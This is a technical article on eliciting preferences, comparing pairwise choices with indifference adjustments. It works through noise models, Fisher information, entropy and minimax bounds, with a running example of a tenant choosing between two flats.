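# Indifference Adjustments and Pairwise Comparisons as Ways of Eliciting Preferences: Information, Noise and Cost

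## What the two formats ask and what their answers mean

Preference elicitation means asking people questions to learn what they value, and how much. Economists use it to value travel time and environmental damage, health researchers to compare treatments, and AI developers to train language models on human judgements. All of these fields use two kinds of question. In a pairwise comparison, the respondent sees two options and says only which one they prefer. In an indifference adjustment, which much of the literature calls matching, the respondent gives the value of one adjustable feature that would make two options equally good. Comparisons are more common, and *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (2026) notes their importance in behavioural economics and marketing. Adjustments can give more detail per question, but they usually take longer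 and have errors of their own.

### Two flats

Suppose a tenant is choosing between two flats. Flat A costs 1,000 euros a month and is 15 minutes from her work. Flat B costs 800 euros a month and is 45 minutes away. In a pairwise comparison, the researcher asks which flat she would take, and she picks A. In an indifference adjustment, the researcher asks how high the rent of A would have to rise before she no longer minded which flat she got, and she says 1,160 euros.

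The second answer yields a preference gap, meaning the difference in value between two options for one person. For this tenant, A is worth 160 euros a month more than the other option. Rent is the measuring good here, meaning the adjustable feature in which she states her answer, but the researcher could have picked another. *Reducing preference reversals* (Pinto-Prades, Sánchez-Martínez and colleagues, 2018) describes the general method. Two options with two features each make four numbers, and the researcher fixes three and asks for the fourth. At the tenant's point of indifference, she pays 360 euros more for a commute 30 minutes shorter, or 12 euros a minute. If every minute counts the same to her, the gap measured in commuting time is about 13 minutes, which is how much longer the commute from A could get before she stopped preferring A.

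Neither format requires money. Sánchez Martínez, Pinto Prades and colleagues, in *The role of non-transparent matching methods in avoiding preference reversals*, cite a 2001 study in which Sumner and Nease asked respondents how many migraine days a month would make 30 years of life exactly as good as 20 years with four migraine days a month. Sumner and Nease also asked for a ​choice between 30 years with ten migraine days a month and 20 years with four.

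Money is a popular unit because it is familiar and five euros is five times one euro. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, make this case for AI training data and state the assumption behind it, which economists call quasi-linearity, that an extra euro matters equally however much the person has already spent. This seems harmless for small differences in rent, but much less so when the rent takes half of someone's income, or when a researcher adds up the answers of rich and poor respondents as though a euro were worth the same to both.

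An adjustment implies a choice. If the tenant would put up with a rent of 1,160 for A and the actual rent is 1,000, she should pick A, and the researcher need not ask. The inference does not run the other way. From her picking A the researcher learns only that her indifference point lies somewhere above 1,000. A second tenant whose indifference point is 1,020 also picks A, and so does a third who would go to 1,300. The comparison gives the sign of the gap and leaves its size open. (All this assumes procedure invariance, the principle that logically equivalent ways of asking reveal the same preference order. Experiments often contradict it.)

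### Why the same person answers differently

The example has so far assumed that the tenant knows her own mind exactly, but real respondents don't. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone started from the observation that a person who judges the same pair several times gives different judgments. Hey, Morone and Schmidt worked with choices between lotteries in *Noise and Bias in Eliciting Preferences* (2007), and saw no reason why the amounts of money people state would not vary too. Response noise is this variation in a person's answers when the same question is repeated and nothing relevant has changed. The tenant, for example, might say 1,090 or 1,250 next week.

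The qualification that nothing relevant has changed matters because if she has since broken her leg and now dreads the commute, her preference itself has changed. *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* distinguishes such dependence on circumstances from response error. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) lists two sources of randomness in choice data: different people want different things, and one person chooses differently when facing the same problem twice.

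The standard way to describe noisy choices is the random-utility model. Each option has a steady value for the person, and at the moment of answering a random error, positive or negative, comes on top of it. She picks whichever option has the higher total at that moment. So she picks A unless the errors happen to favour B by more than A's real lead, and the probability depends on how large the lead is compared with the noise:

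$$P(\text{A chosen}) = F\left(\frac{g}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here $g$ is the preference gap in favour of A, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise in the difference between the two options, and $F$ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when the gap is zero. The model is Thurstone's if $F$ is the normal curve and Bradley-Terry if $F$ is the logistic curve. Cattelan (2012) describes both in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*.

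The choice of curve makes little difference over most of the range. If the noise in the tenant's comparisons has a standard deviation of 100 euros, the formula gives these probabilities that she picks A:

| Preference gap in favour of A (euros a month) | Normal curve | Logistic curve, same standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 20 | 57.9% | 59.0% |
| 60 | 72.6% | 74.8% |
| 160 | 94.5% | 94.8% |
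| 300 | 99.9% | 99.6% |

(Software for the logistic version usually reports a scale parameter rather than the standard deviation, and it is about 0.55 times as large.) The probabilities hardly differ between gaps of 160 and 300. This is why, when one option is far ahead, a single comparison provides little Fisher information, which measures how precisely an answer lets us estimate the unknown gap.

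McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, traces the logistic curve to an axiom of the psychologist Duncan Luce, roughly that the odds between two options stay the same when a third becomes available. The economist Jacob Marschak brought the work of Thurstone and Luce into economics in 1960, and he and Block proved that every model of Luce's kind can be derived from some random-utility model.

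Thurstone was also careful about where $\sigma$ comes from. If the impressions of the two options fluctuate with standard deviations $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$ and have correlation $r$, the noise in their difference is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2r\,\sigma_A\sigma_B}$$

His example was a judge of handwriting in a generous mood. Both specimens look better than usual, so the errors are correlated and much of the mood's effect cancels out of the comparison. If the two impressions are equally noisy and their errors are unrelated, there is no such cancellation, and the noise in the difference is about 1.41 times the noise in either impression.

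Adjustments need an error term too. In the model of Hey and colleagues, a choice depends on the sign of a money gap plus a random error, while a stated value is the true value plus a random error. The errors have a separate standard deviation for each method. Sriwastava and Reichert, in *Reducing Sample Size Requirements by Extending Discrete Choice Experiments to Indifference Elicitation*, also give the indifference point its own error model. When both errors are in euros, the noise ratio is the standard deviation for adjustments divided by the one for comparisons.

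A noisy adjustment can also get the direction wrong. Suppose the second tenant, whose true gap is only 20 euros, also makes adjustments with a normal error that has a standard deviation of 100. About 42% of the time, she will state a figure below 1,000, which implies that she prefers B. She would pick B equally often in a comparison. With a noise ratio of one and no bias, the adjustment is therefore as reliable about direction as the comparison, and it also gives information about size. If adjustments are much noisier than comparisons, that information comes with less reliability about direction.

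### Measuring size with yes-or-no answers

It would be easy to conclude that comparisons can only rank. They can do more, in two ways.

One way to get the size of a preference from pairwise comparisons is to look at proportions. Cattelan analyses the answers of 303 students in Vienna who compared six European universities, two at a time, as places to spend a term abroad. Between London and Paris, 186 chose London, 91 chose Paris and 26 had no preference. The Thurstone model, fitted to all the pairs, puts London 0.42 units of noise ahead of Paris, which corresponds to a 66% chance that a student prefers London. Because the difference is measured in units of noise, converting it into euros or months requires further data. The scale also has no zero point, so two students can give identical answers even if one would be happy at any of the universities and the other would rather stay at home.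 An adjustment of one university against another would also lack a zero point, since it too measures only a difference.

The proportions also come from a group, so $\sigma$ can reflect disagreement between people as well as response noise. McFadden points out that one person with fluctuating tastes is formally equivalent to a population of people with fixed but different tastes, each answering once. An analyst therefore can't tell from such data alone how much of the spread is noise and how much is disagreement.

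The other way is to include the measuring good in the comparison. The tenant chooses between flat A with 100 euros more in rent and flat B. Her preference for A shrinks from 160 to 60 euros, and the chance that she picks A drops from 94.5% to 72.6%. In general, with $x$ euros added to the rent of A, the chance is $F((g-x)/\sigma)$, which falls to one half when $x$ equals the gap $g$. Two such proportions are enough to recover both the gap and $\sigma$ without asking the tenant to name a figure. On the normal curve, 94.5% corresponds to 1.6 units of noise and 72.6% to 0.6, so 100 euros are worth one unit, $\sigma$ is 100 and the gap is 160.

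Surveys can use many pairwise comparisons to estimate what a feature is worth in money. *Designing and Conducting Stated Choice Experiments*, by Bliemer and Rose, shows a typical task in which the respondent picks one of two laptops that differ in processor, disk and price. Because price varies from task to task, the analyst can estimate how much a change in price and a better processor each shift the choice. Dividing the processor's effect by the effect of a one-unit change in price gives the value of the better processor in money.

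A series of comparisons can also narrow down one person's indifference point. The tenant picks A at a rent of 1,100, picks B when A costs 1,200, and picks A again at 1,150, so her indifference point appears to lie between 1,150 and 1,200. In adaptive comparisons like these, the researcher chooses each new pair based on earlier answers. Pinto-Prades and colleagues call the procedure choice-based matching. The researcher may take the middle of the final interval or ask for an exact figure within it. Because answers are noisy, there is a 27% chance that the tenant picks B at the first question. If the researcher then tests only rents below 1,100, the procedure cannot reach her indifference point of 1,160.

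A choice list sets out the whole series of comparisons in advance as a table, one per row, with the rent of A rising from row to row. The row where the respondent switches to B brackets the indifference point. Andersen, Harrison and colleagues (2006), in *Elicitation using multiple price list formats*, say the list's main advantage is that respondents can understand it fairly easily. The drawbacks they note are that the answer is an interval and may depend on how the researcher frames the table. Some respondents switch back and forth, so they have no single switching row, though an analyst could still fit the curve $F$ to all their answers.

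Both formats can therefore measure the size of a preference. But each pairwise comparison shows which option a person prefers, while each indifference adjustment shows by how much, so the number of questions a researcher needs differs between the two.

### Names for adjustments, and formats in between

Adjustments go by different names in different fields, mostly according to the measuring good:

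- A certainty equivalent is the sure amount of money a person finds exactly as good as a given gamble. Hey and colleagues asked for it with lotteries whose prizes ran up to 40 pounds.
- Willingness to pay is the largest sum a person would give up for an improvement. Whitfill and Slocum asked annotators what it would be worth to them to get one chatbot response instead of another.
- A time trade-off adjusts years of life. The respondent states how many years in full health would be as good as, say, ten years with a chronic illness.
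- A standard gamble adjusts a probability. The respondent states the chance of full health, with death as the other outcome, at which a risky treatment would be as good as living with the illness for certain.

Pinto-Prades and colleagues report that health economists often run the two health techniques as sequences of comparisons. A reader therefore cannot tell from a technique's name which format a study used, and has to check what the respondents saw.

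Some questions fall between the two formats. In a strength rating, the respondent picks an option and says how strongly she prefers it, such as mildly or strongly. Cattelan describes the usual model, in which each box covers a range between two thresholds and the respondent ticks the one that contains the momentary difference between the options. "Strongly" might begin at 150 euros for the tenant and at 400 for her neighbour, and neither has told the researcher. The rating narrows down the gap but doesn't give its size in any measuring good. Other designs combine the formats. In *Correcting for Starting Point Bias in the Elicitation of Willingness to Pay*, Burone and Leitner (2025) asked respondents two yes-or-no questions about a price for better health, then asked some of them to state an exact amount.

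### Scoring one flat is a different task

Finally, suppose the researcher shows the tenant flat A by itself and asks for a mark out of ten, then does the same for flat B. The tenant gives 7 and 6. In papers, "cardinal" feedback often refers to ratings like these, but they are not adjustments. The tenant has not said what she would give up for anything, so a point on her scale can't be converted into rent or minutes. Whitfill and Slocum object that a score of 5 out of 5 is not in any meaningful sense five times as good as 1 out of 5, and add that annotators often find it unclear how to score a single example.

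According to Cattelan, researchers can pool absolute ratings from two separate studies, whereas they can link two sets of comparisons only if the studies share at least one item. But the tenant may easily tell two flats apart side by side even if both get a 7. If the tenant scores A on a cheerful day and B on a gloomy one, the effect of mood, which would have cancelled out in Thurstone's comparison, remains in the difference between the scores. Evidence that such scores are noisy or inconsistent is therefore not by itself evidence against indifference adjustments.

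The number of items on the screen doesn't reliably show which task a study set. Asking someone's willingness to pay for flat A alone is still an adjustment, because the other option is to keep the money. The number does matter if the researcher compares A with B by subtracting two such valuations, because each has its own error. If the errors are independent and equally variable, the difference is about 1.41 times as noisy as either valuation. The tenant who adjusted the rent of A directly against B made only one such error. Hey and colleagues elicited certainty equivalents one lottery at a time, so subtracting two of them would combine two errors.

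## Statistical theory: how much one answer reveals as the preference gap grows

In comparisons, the tenant would pick B five or six times in a hundred if the preference gap were 160 euros a month, and about once in a thousand if it were 300. A researcher using only comparisons would need a lot of questions to tell these rates apart. With adjustments, the tenant's answers would scatter around 1,160 euros in the first case and around 1,300 in the second. Fisher information quantifies this difference in how much an answer reveals.

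### Fisher information in one answer

An answer is informative about the gap $g$ if its probability changes noticeably when $g$ changes a little. To calculate the Fisher information, take the logarithm of the probability of the answer, differentiate it with respect to $g$, square the result, and average over the answers the person might give:

$$I(g) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial}{\partial g}\log p(\text{answer}\mid g)\right)^2\right]$$

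Information from independent answers adds up, so $n$ answers give a total of $nI$. No unbiased estimate of the gap can then have a variance below $1/(nI)$.

Write $s_a$ for the standard deviation of the noise in adjustments and $s_c$ for that in comparisons, both in euros. An adjustment gives a figure $x$ that varies normally around the true gap. The logarithm of its density is $-(x-g)^2/2s_a^2$ plus a constant, and the derivative of that is $(x-g)/s_a^2$. Since $(x-g)^2$ is $s_a^2$ on average,

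$$I_{\text{adjustment}} = \frac{s_a^2}{s_a^4} = \frac{1}{s_a^2}$$

The gap has dropped out of the formula. If the errors have a standard deviation of 100 euros whatever the gap, an adjustment locates a gap of 300 euros as precisely as one of 20. (This also assumes that the stated figures centre on the true gap. Fisher information measures random error, and a biased question stays biased however often the researcher asks it.)

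A comparison has only two possible answers. Let $P$ be the probability that the tenant picks A and $P'$ the rate at which it changes with the gap. The derivative of the log-probability is $P'/P$ if she picks A and $-P'/(1-P)$ if she picks B. Squaring both and weighting them by $P$ and $1-P$ gives $P'^2/[P(1-P)]$. With normal noise, $P = \Phi(d)$ and $P' = \phi(d)/s_c$, where $d = g/s_c$ is the gap in units of noise, $\phi$ is the bell curve and $\Phi$ is the area under it to the left of $d$. Therefore

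$$I_{\text{comparison}} = \frac{w(d)}{s_c^2}, \qquad w(d) = \frac{\phi(d)^2}{\Phi(d)\,[1-\Phi(d)]}$$

The numerator of $w$ reflects how much the chance of picking A changes with the gap, and the denominator is the variance of a yes-or-no answer. Both shrink as the gap grows, but the numerator shrinks much faster.

Dividing one formula by the other gives the number of comparisons that match one adjustment, which is $1/(r^2 w(d))$ for a noise ratio $r = s_a/s_c$:

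| Gap in units of comparison noise, $d$ | Chance of picking A | $w(d)$ | Comparisons equal to one adjustment, noise ratio 1 | The same, noise ratio 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 0.637 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 84.1% | 0.439 | 2.3 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 97.7% | 0.131 | 7.6 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 0.0146 | 69 | 17 |

If the noise in the tenant's answers has a standard deviation of 100 euros in both formats, her gap of 160 euros corresponds to $d = 1.6$, and one adjustment gives as much information as about 4.2 comparisons. The equivalent is about 1.6 comparisons for a tenant with a gap of 20 euros and 69 comparisons for one with a gap of 300 euros.

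The last column shows how much the comparison between formats depends on the noise ratio. Doubling the noise in adjustments cuts their information to a quarter, so near indifference one comparison gives as much information as about two and a half adjustments. The two formats then give equal information at a gap of about 1.56 units, where the tenant picks A 94% of the time. If the noise ratio is below 1.25, an adjustment gives more information at every gap. These figures are per answer, and an adjustment usually takes longer than a comparison, so they don't show which format gives more information per unit of time.

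A figure below one in that column is possible. If people don't choose by first working out two numbers and then subtracting them, a direct comparison can be more reliable than the sign of an adjustment. The argument against this is that a researcher can turn any adjustment into a choice by keeping only its sign, and throwing away data can't add information. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, discuss this argument for numeric scores and comparisons, and find that it wrongly assumes both kinds of answer contain the same noise.

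Engineers have studied the same function in other settings. *Mean Estimation from One-Bit Measurements* (Kipnis and Duchi, 2019) considers how well an analyst can estimate the mean of a distribution from one yes-or-no message about each observation, such as whether it exceeds a threshold. A pairwise comparison is such a message, since it reports whether the momentary gap exceeds zero. With normal noise, the analyst needs at least $\pi/2$, or about 1.57, times as many observations as someone who sees the full numbers. This ratio is the first entry in the table. If the threshold is two or more standard deviations from the mean, the efficiency falls below 0.15, and further out it approaches $d\,\phi(d)$. At four standard deviations, one adjustment of equal noise gives as much information as about 1,770 comparisons.

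*Gridless Parameter Estimation for One-Bit MIMO Radar with Time-Varying Thresholds* (2019) reports the same ceiling, $2/\pi$ or about 0.64, for radar receivers that record only the sign of a signal. The loss is again worst when the signal is strong compared with the noise, because a sign that never changes can't reveal how strong the signal is.

### The gap in the question can differ from the gap of interest

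These formulas use the gap between the two options as shown on the screen. If the researcher adds $x$ euros to the rent of A, the information in the comparison becomes $w((g-x)/s_c)/s_c^2$. For the tenant with a gap of 300, adding 300 euros brings her to indifference, and one indifference adjustment is then worth 1.6 comparisons instead of 69. But the researcher has to know roughly where her indifference point lies before choosing the rent. Kipnis and Duchi prove that, in large samples, a single round of preliminary answers is enough to reach the 1.57 limit.

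Intermediate options can also help. Suppose the gap between A and B is 400 euros, and three more flats lie between them at steps of 100. The researcher can compare each flat with its neighbour and add up the four estimated gaps. Each estimate adds its own error, but if the noise is the same for every pair, about 36 comparisons in total match one direct adjustment, compared with 1,770 if the researcher only shows A and B. Comparisons are therefore a poor way to measure a large gap directly, but a researcher with suitable intermediate options can avoid much of the loss.

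Fisher information is also a large-sample measure, and large gaps require very large samples. If the tenant with a gap of 300 answers 100 comparisons between the original flats, there is an 87% chance that she picks A every time. If she does, the gap that best fits the data is infinite. So the 69 comparisons given in the table cannot be relied on to produce a usable estimate.

### The logistic curve

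With logistic noise, the probability of picking A is $P = 1/(1+e^{-g/b})$, where $b$ is the scale parameter. Its rate of change is $P(1-P)/b$, and the general formula simplifies to

$$I_{\text{comparison}} = \frac{P(1-P)}{b^2}$$

The information is now proportional to the variance of the choice. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) derives the same weight and illustrates it with an online retailer that shows customers one product at a time, to buy or skip. Most customers skip most products. They almost always skip both the products they mildly dislike and the products they can't stand, so the retailer can hardly tell the two apart.

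The logistic and normal curves have the same standard deviation when $b$ is about 0.55 times $s_c$. With that scaling, an adjustment with normal noise and a noise ratio of one gives as much information as 1.2 logistic comparisons at $d=0$, 2.5 at $d=1$, 12 at $d=2$ and 71 at $d=3$. These figures are similar to those for the normal curve, but at $d=4$ the logistic figure is about 430, a quarter of the normal one. Information falls roughly as $e^{-1.8d}$ under the logistic curve and as $e^{-d^2/2}$ under the normal curve.

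The table depends on the shape of the noise as well as its size. Kipnis and Duchi restrict their theorems to distributions for which a comparison is most informative at zero gap, and point out that the uniform distribution isn't one of them. If noise is equally likely to take any value between −200 and 200 euros and never falls outside that range, a comparison becomes more informative as the gap approaches 200, because a pick of B, though rare, reveals a lot about the gap. Beyond 200 the tenant always picks A, and the information is zero. Few people would model human judgement this way.

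### The same fact in bits

A choice between two options can provide at most one bit of information, as Shah and colleagues note, and it reaches that limit only if both answers are equally likely in advance. The entropy of the choice measures how unpredictable it is:

$$H(P) = -P\log_2 P - (1-P)\log_2(1-P)$$

With normally distributed noise, the entropy of the answer is 1 bit when the preference gap is zero, 0.63 bits when the gap is one standard deviation of the noise, 0.16 at two and 0.015 at three. When the gap is large, someone who already knows its size and direction can predict the answer and learns almost nothing by asking.

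Entropy is only an upper limit on what an answer reveals. If the tenant decides by tossing a coin, every answer has one bit of entropy but tells the researcher nothing about the flats. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) makes this point about people who compare AI responses for training data. An annotator who skims two long answers may pick either one about half the time, even though one contains a serious mistake. Xing models the log-odds of a choice as the preference gap multiplied by the annotator's attention to the comparison, plus a term for habits such as favouring the first answer. The information about the gap is then proportional to the square of attention, so halving attention quadruples the number of labels needed to detect the direction of a small gap.

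The information an answer gives about the gap, called mutual information, is the entropy of the answer minus the entropy that would remain if the researcher already knew the gap. It depends on what the researcher believed beforehand. Suppose the researcher knows that the tenant's gap is either 200 or 300 euros, each equally likely, and that the noise has a standard deviation of 100 euros in both formats. One comparison between A and B then gives about 0.008 bits of information about which gap is the true one, while one adjustment gives about 0.16 bits, or 19 times as much.

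Comparisons do much better when the researcher doesn't yet know which flat she prefers. If the possible gaps follow a normal distribution around zero with a standard deviation of 300 euros, the first comparison gives about 0.67 bits and an adjustment gives 1.66, only two and a half times as much. For a fixed pair, most of the information from comparisons comes from the first few answers, which show which flat she prefers. Later answers add information about the size of the gap, but each adds very little when the gap is large.

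### If errors in adjustments grow with the gap

The table assumes that adjustments are equally noisy at every gap. This may be too generous to them. A tenant who would pay 20 euros more for A might be off by 10, while one who would pay 600 more might easily be off by 200. Suppose, then, that the standard deviation of an adjustment is a fixed fraction $k$ of the gap, so that $s_a = kg$. The Fisher information is

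$$I_{\text{adjustment}} = \frac{1}{k^2g^2} + \frac{2}{g^2}$$

The first term comes from the average of the stated figures. The second comes from their spread, which also depends on the gap, so a researcher who knows $k$ could learn something about the gap from the spread alone. Both terms are inversely proportional to the square of the gap, so doubling the gap cuts the information to a quarter.

The information in a comparison with constant noise falls far more steeply, by a factor of about 230 with the normal curve and 36 with the logistic curve as the gap goes from two to four units of noise. In an extreme case, $k$ is one, so the typical error in an adjustment is as large as the gap. The first term alone then makes an adjustment as informative as 1.9 normal-noise comparisons at two units, 7.6 at three and about 110 at four. The growing errors reduce the advantage of adjustments considerably,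 but they don't remove it at large gaps.

This conclusion also holds for curves with heavier tails than these two. Suppose the chance of picking the worse option falls only as a power of the gap, $d^{-\alpha}$ for some positive $\alpha$. The slope of the choice probability then falls as $d^{-\alpha-1}$. Information is the squared slope divided by the variance of the choice, so it falls as $d^{-\alpha-2}$, which is still faster than $d^{-2}$.

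This depends on comparison noise being constant across gaps. If comparison noise also grew in proportion to the gap, $d$ would be the same at every gap, and the tenant would pick A equally often whether she preferred it by 20 euros or by 600. Repeating the comparison would show which flat she prefers but not by how much.

### Reading size from choice frequencies

If there is no response noise, the tenant picks A over B every time, whatever the size of the gap, so her answers don't reveal how large it is. The same problem arises with any fixed set of options. If she always picks A over B and B over C, every assignment of values in that order fits her answers equally well.

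The missing sizes can change which decision is best. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) gives an example with a safe action worth 0 and a risky action with equal chances of winning some amount or losing 10. A person who compares these outcomes without error ranks winning above the safe outcome and losing below it, whether the prize is 1 or 100. But the risky action has the higher average value only if the prize exceeds 10. The researcher could settle this by asking the person to compare the safe action with the gamble itself, or by varying an amount across a series of comparisons. Perfectly consistent answers leave the sizes unidentified only when the comparisons are fixed.

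Noise therefore makes it possible to infer the size of a preference. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, find that noiseless comparisons reveal only the order of the options, while comparisons with logistic noise also reveal the relative sizes of the preferences between them. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) states this formally for an observer who compares whole sequences of events. If the choice probabilities follow a logistic curve, together they determine the value of every sequence except for an unknown constant added to all of them. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the same limit for AI training, where developers commonly fit the logistic model to people's choices between two responses.

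But these results assume that the shape of the noise curve is known. Suppose a tenant picks A 94.5% of the time, and the researcher knows that the standard deviation of the noise is 100 euros. The normal curve implies a gap of 160 euros and the logistic curve 157. If she picks A 99.9% of the time, the estimates are 309 and 381 euros. The 72-euro difference comes entirely from the assumed curve. If the researcher doesn't know the standard deviation either, choices between the same two flats reveal only the ratio of the gap to the standard deviation.

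Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018) point out in *Time Will Tell* that inferring even the direction of a preference from choices requires an assumption about noise. Suppose that nine times out of ten the tenant values A at 20 euros more than B, but one time in ten she thinks of the busy street outside and values it at 380 euros less. She picks A 90% of the time, yet her average gap is 20 euros in favour of B, and the noise around that average has a mean of zero. Assuming that noise is symmetric rules this out, so the option chosen more often is the preferred one. A stronger assumption, that the noise has the same distribution for every pair, also lets a researcher rank two options that each person has compared only with a third. To calculate the size of a preference from choice frequencies, the researcher also has to specify the curve that relates the two.

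Such assumptions have changed the conclusions of studies. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues cite work by Buschena and Zilberman, who analysed a set of choices between gambles. Alternatives to expected utility theory, the standard economic model of choice under risk, fitted the data better when Buschena and Zilberman assumed that noise was equally large for every choice, but not when they let the amount of noise vary.

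Varying noise can also produce a wrong ranking even when most choices in every pair favour the better item. Xing constructs such a case with three items, in which the fitted logistic model puts the second-best item first. For example, a tenant's true order of three flats might be A, B, C, but A's big advantage over C might be something she rarely notices in a listing, such as thick walls. Out of 1,000 comparisons per pair, she might pick A over B 525 times, A over C 525 times and B over C 622 times. A then wins 1,050 comparisons in total and B wins 1,097. When every pair appears equally often, the logistic model ranks options by total wins, so B comes first. More data of the same kind would not correct the error, because the model treats a difference that is hard to see as a small one.

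Adjustments also need an assumption, though a weaker one. The tenant who is sometimes bothered by the street would state a rent of 1,020 nine times out of ten and 620 otherwise. The average, 980, implies a preference for B, while the median, 1,020, implies a preference for A, so the researcher has to decide which one represents her preference. But the stated figures at least show that her valuations are skewed, which a record of 90 picks of A and 10 of B would not.

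A researcher using comparisons can rely less on the noise curve by varying the rent to find the point at which the tenant picks A half the time. This requires only that the tenant's errors fall equally often on either side. The estimate depends little on the tails of the curve, where the normal and logistic models differ most. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues describe an early example, a 1951 experiment in which Mosteller and Nogee offered people bets and treated those accepted about half the time as points of indifference.

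Another remedy is to record how long each choice takes, since people tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* uses a model in which evidence builds up at a rate equal to the preference gap until it reaches a threshold. If picks of A count as +1 and picks of B as −1, the average choice divided by the average decision time is proportional to the gap. When A is strongly preferred, the average choice stays close to +1, but decision time keeps falling as the gap grows, so it still reflects the size of the gap. In simulations based on three real datasets, adding response times made it easier to identify the best option. This approach replaces an assumption about noise with one about how speed relates to preference, but Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that a fairly weak form of the new assumption can be enough to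 show which option a person prefers.

### Worst-case bounds for many options

Researchers often want to value many options at once. The 2014 paper by Shah and colleagues and its successor, *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015), analyse this problem using the minimax error. The minimax error is the average squared error of the best possible estimation method when the true values are as unfavourable as the assumptions allow.

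Both papers mainly contrast pairwise comparisons with scores for single items, but they also include a model in which each answer is the difference between two options plus normal noise. This model, which the 2014 paper calls "paired linear", describes an indifference adjustment whose errors have constant variance and no bias. In the models for comparisons, the researcher sees only which option was chosen, and the noise is either normal or logistic.

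Suppose there are $m$ options and $n$ answers, and all the true values lie between $-B$ and $B$, so that the largest possible gap is $2B$. Write $\sigma$ for the noise parameter, which is the standard deviation in the normal models and the scale in the logistic one. Leaving out constant factors, the upper bounds in the 2014 paper are:

| Type of answer | Upper bound on the worst-case error |
|---|---|
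| Measured difference, normal noise | $m\sigma^2/n$ |
| Choice, normal noise | $(m\sigma^2/n)\times 1/\kappa^2$, where $\kappa = \Phi(2B/\sigma)\,[1-\Phi(2B/\sigma)]$ |
| Choice, logistic noise | $(m\sigma^2/n)\times (e^{B/\sigma}+e^{-B/\sigma})^4$ |

(The error here gives more weight to pairs that the researcher asks about more often.) The term $m\sigma^2/n$ appears in every row. For a given range of values, the bounds therefore shrink at the same rate in both formats as the researcher collects more answers, and the 2015 paper stresses this similarity. The formats differ in how their bounds depend on the range. The bound for measured differences doesn't contain $B$. In the bound for choices with normal noise, $\kappa$ is the variance of a choice at the largest possible gap, and it is close to zero when that choice is nearly certain. If the largest gap rises from one to two units of noise,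 this bound becomes 36 times as large, while the bound in the logistic model becomes 3.5 times as large.

The constants in these bounds are very loose. When the largest gap is two units of noise, the upper bound for choices with normal noise is more than 500 million times the lower bound. Researchers therefore can't use the theorems to work out how many comparisons would replace an adjustment, and the Fisher information is a better guide. A rising upper bound also doesn't prove that the actual error rises, since the lower bound for these choices gets smaller as the range widens. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are loose when gaps are large compared with noise, and in 2015 they left tighter constants to future work.

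A separate result in the 2015 paper avoids this problem. If the range of values is unlimited, the minimax error of comparisons is infinite, however many comparisons the researcher collects. The better option wins each comparison with a probability of at least one half, so the chance that it wins all $n$ comparisons is at least $1/2^n$, which is never zero. When this happens, the data fit the true values no better than the same values multiplied by a million, so there is no limit to how wrong an estimate can be. For measured differences, Shah and colleagues prove a finite error bound that holds even when the range is unlimited.

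In practice, a researcher who estimates the size of preference gaps from fixed comparisons has to assume a maximum gap or use some other prior belief about plausible values. If a tenant picks A a hundred times out of a hundred, the best-fitting gap is whatever maximum the researcher assumed, whether 500 euros or 1,000.

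## Models of response noise and the bias they predict in each format

The information formulas assume that noise is centred on the true gap and equally large for every pair. Whether real answers are like that depends on where the noise comes from. Competing models of the noise disagree about which format gives biased answers and in which direction. Economists have encountered this disagreement when studying the common ratio effect, a famous finding about risk that only some noise models explain away.

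### Errors added to the value of each option

The simplest random-utility model adds an independent error with the same spread to each option's utility, so the probability that the tenant chooses one option over another depends only on the gap between their utilities. Economists call such models Fechnerian, after the nineteenth-century psychologist Gustav Fechner.

For adjustments, the model must also convert satisfaction into euros, because the error is in satisfaction and the answer is in euros. Suppose each euro of rent up to 1,160 lowers the tenant's satisfaction by one unit, and each euro above that lowers it by two, because she would have to cut back on food. An error of 100 units against A makes her state 1,060, but the same error in favour of A makes her state only 1,210. If both are equally likely, her answers average 1,135, which is 25 euros too low. If the errors varied in size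 but were still symmetric, the median answer would be 1,160, because converting satisfaction into euros preserves the order of the answers.

### Tastes that vary from one answer to the next

Other models treat the taste itself as random. The tenant's adjustment implied that saving a minute of commuting was worth 12 euros to her. Suppose this value varies from answer to answer with a standard deviation of 3.33 euros. Flat A saves 30 minutes and costs 200 euros more, so the gap averages 160 euros with a standard deviation of 100, and she picks A 94.5% of the time, as before.

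The models make different predictions when the differences between the flats double, so that A saves 60 minutes and costs 400 euros more. With added errors of a fixed size, the tenant would pick A 99.9% of the time. With varying tastes, the gap and its spread both double, so she would still pick A 94.5% of the time. In that model, her adjustments would remain centred on the true gap but scatter twice as widely.

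The models also differ when one flat is plainly worse. If two flats have the same commute and one costs 100 euros more, the tenant never picks the more expensive one in the model with varying tastes, but picks it 16% of the time in the model with added errors, if those errors have a standard deviation of 100 euros.

### Differences too small to notice

People may also treat two options as equal when the difference between them is small. In a threshold model, the tenant picks A if the gap she perceives, including noise, is above some amount, picks B if it is below the negative of that amount, and otherwise has no preference. Suppose the threshold is 50 euros, the true gap is 30 and the noise has a standard deviation of 20. She then has no preference 84% of the time. If the researcher makes her choose anyway and she tosses a coin whenever she has no preference, she picks A 58% of the time overall,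 compared with 93% if there were no threshold. A researcher who knew the noise but not the threshold would estimate the gap at 4 euros.

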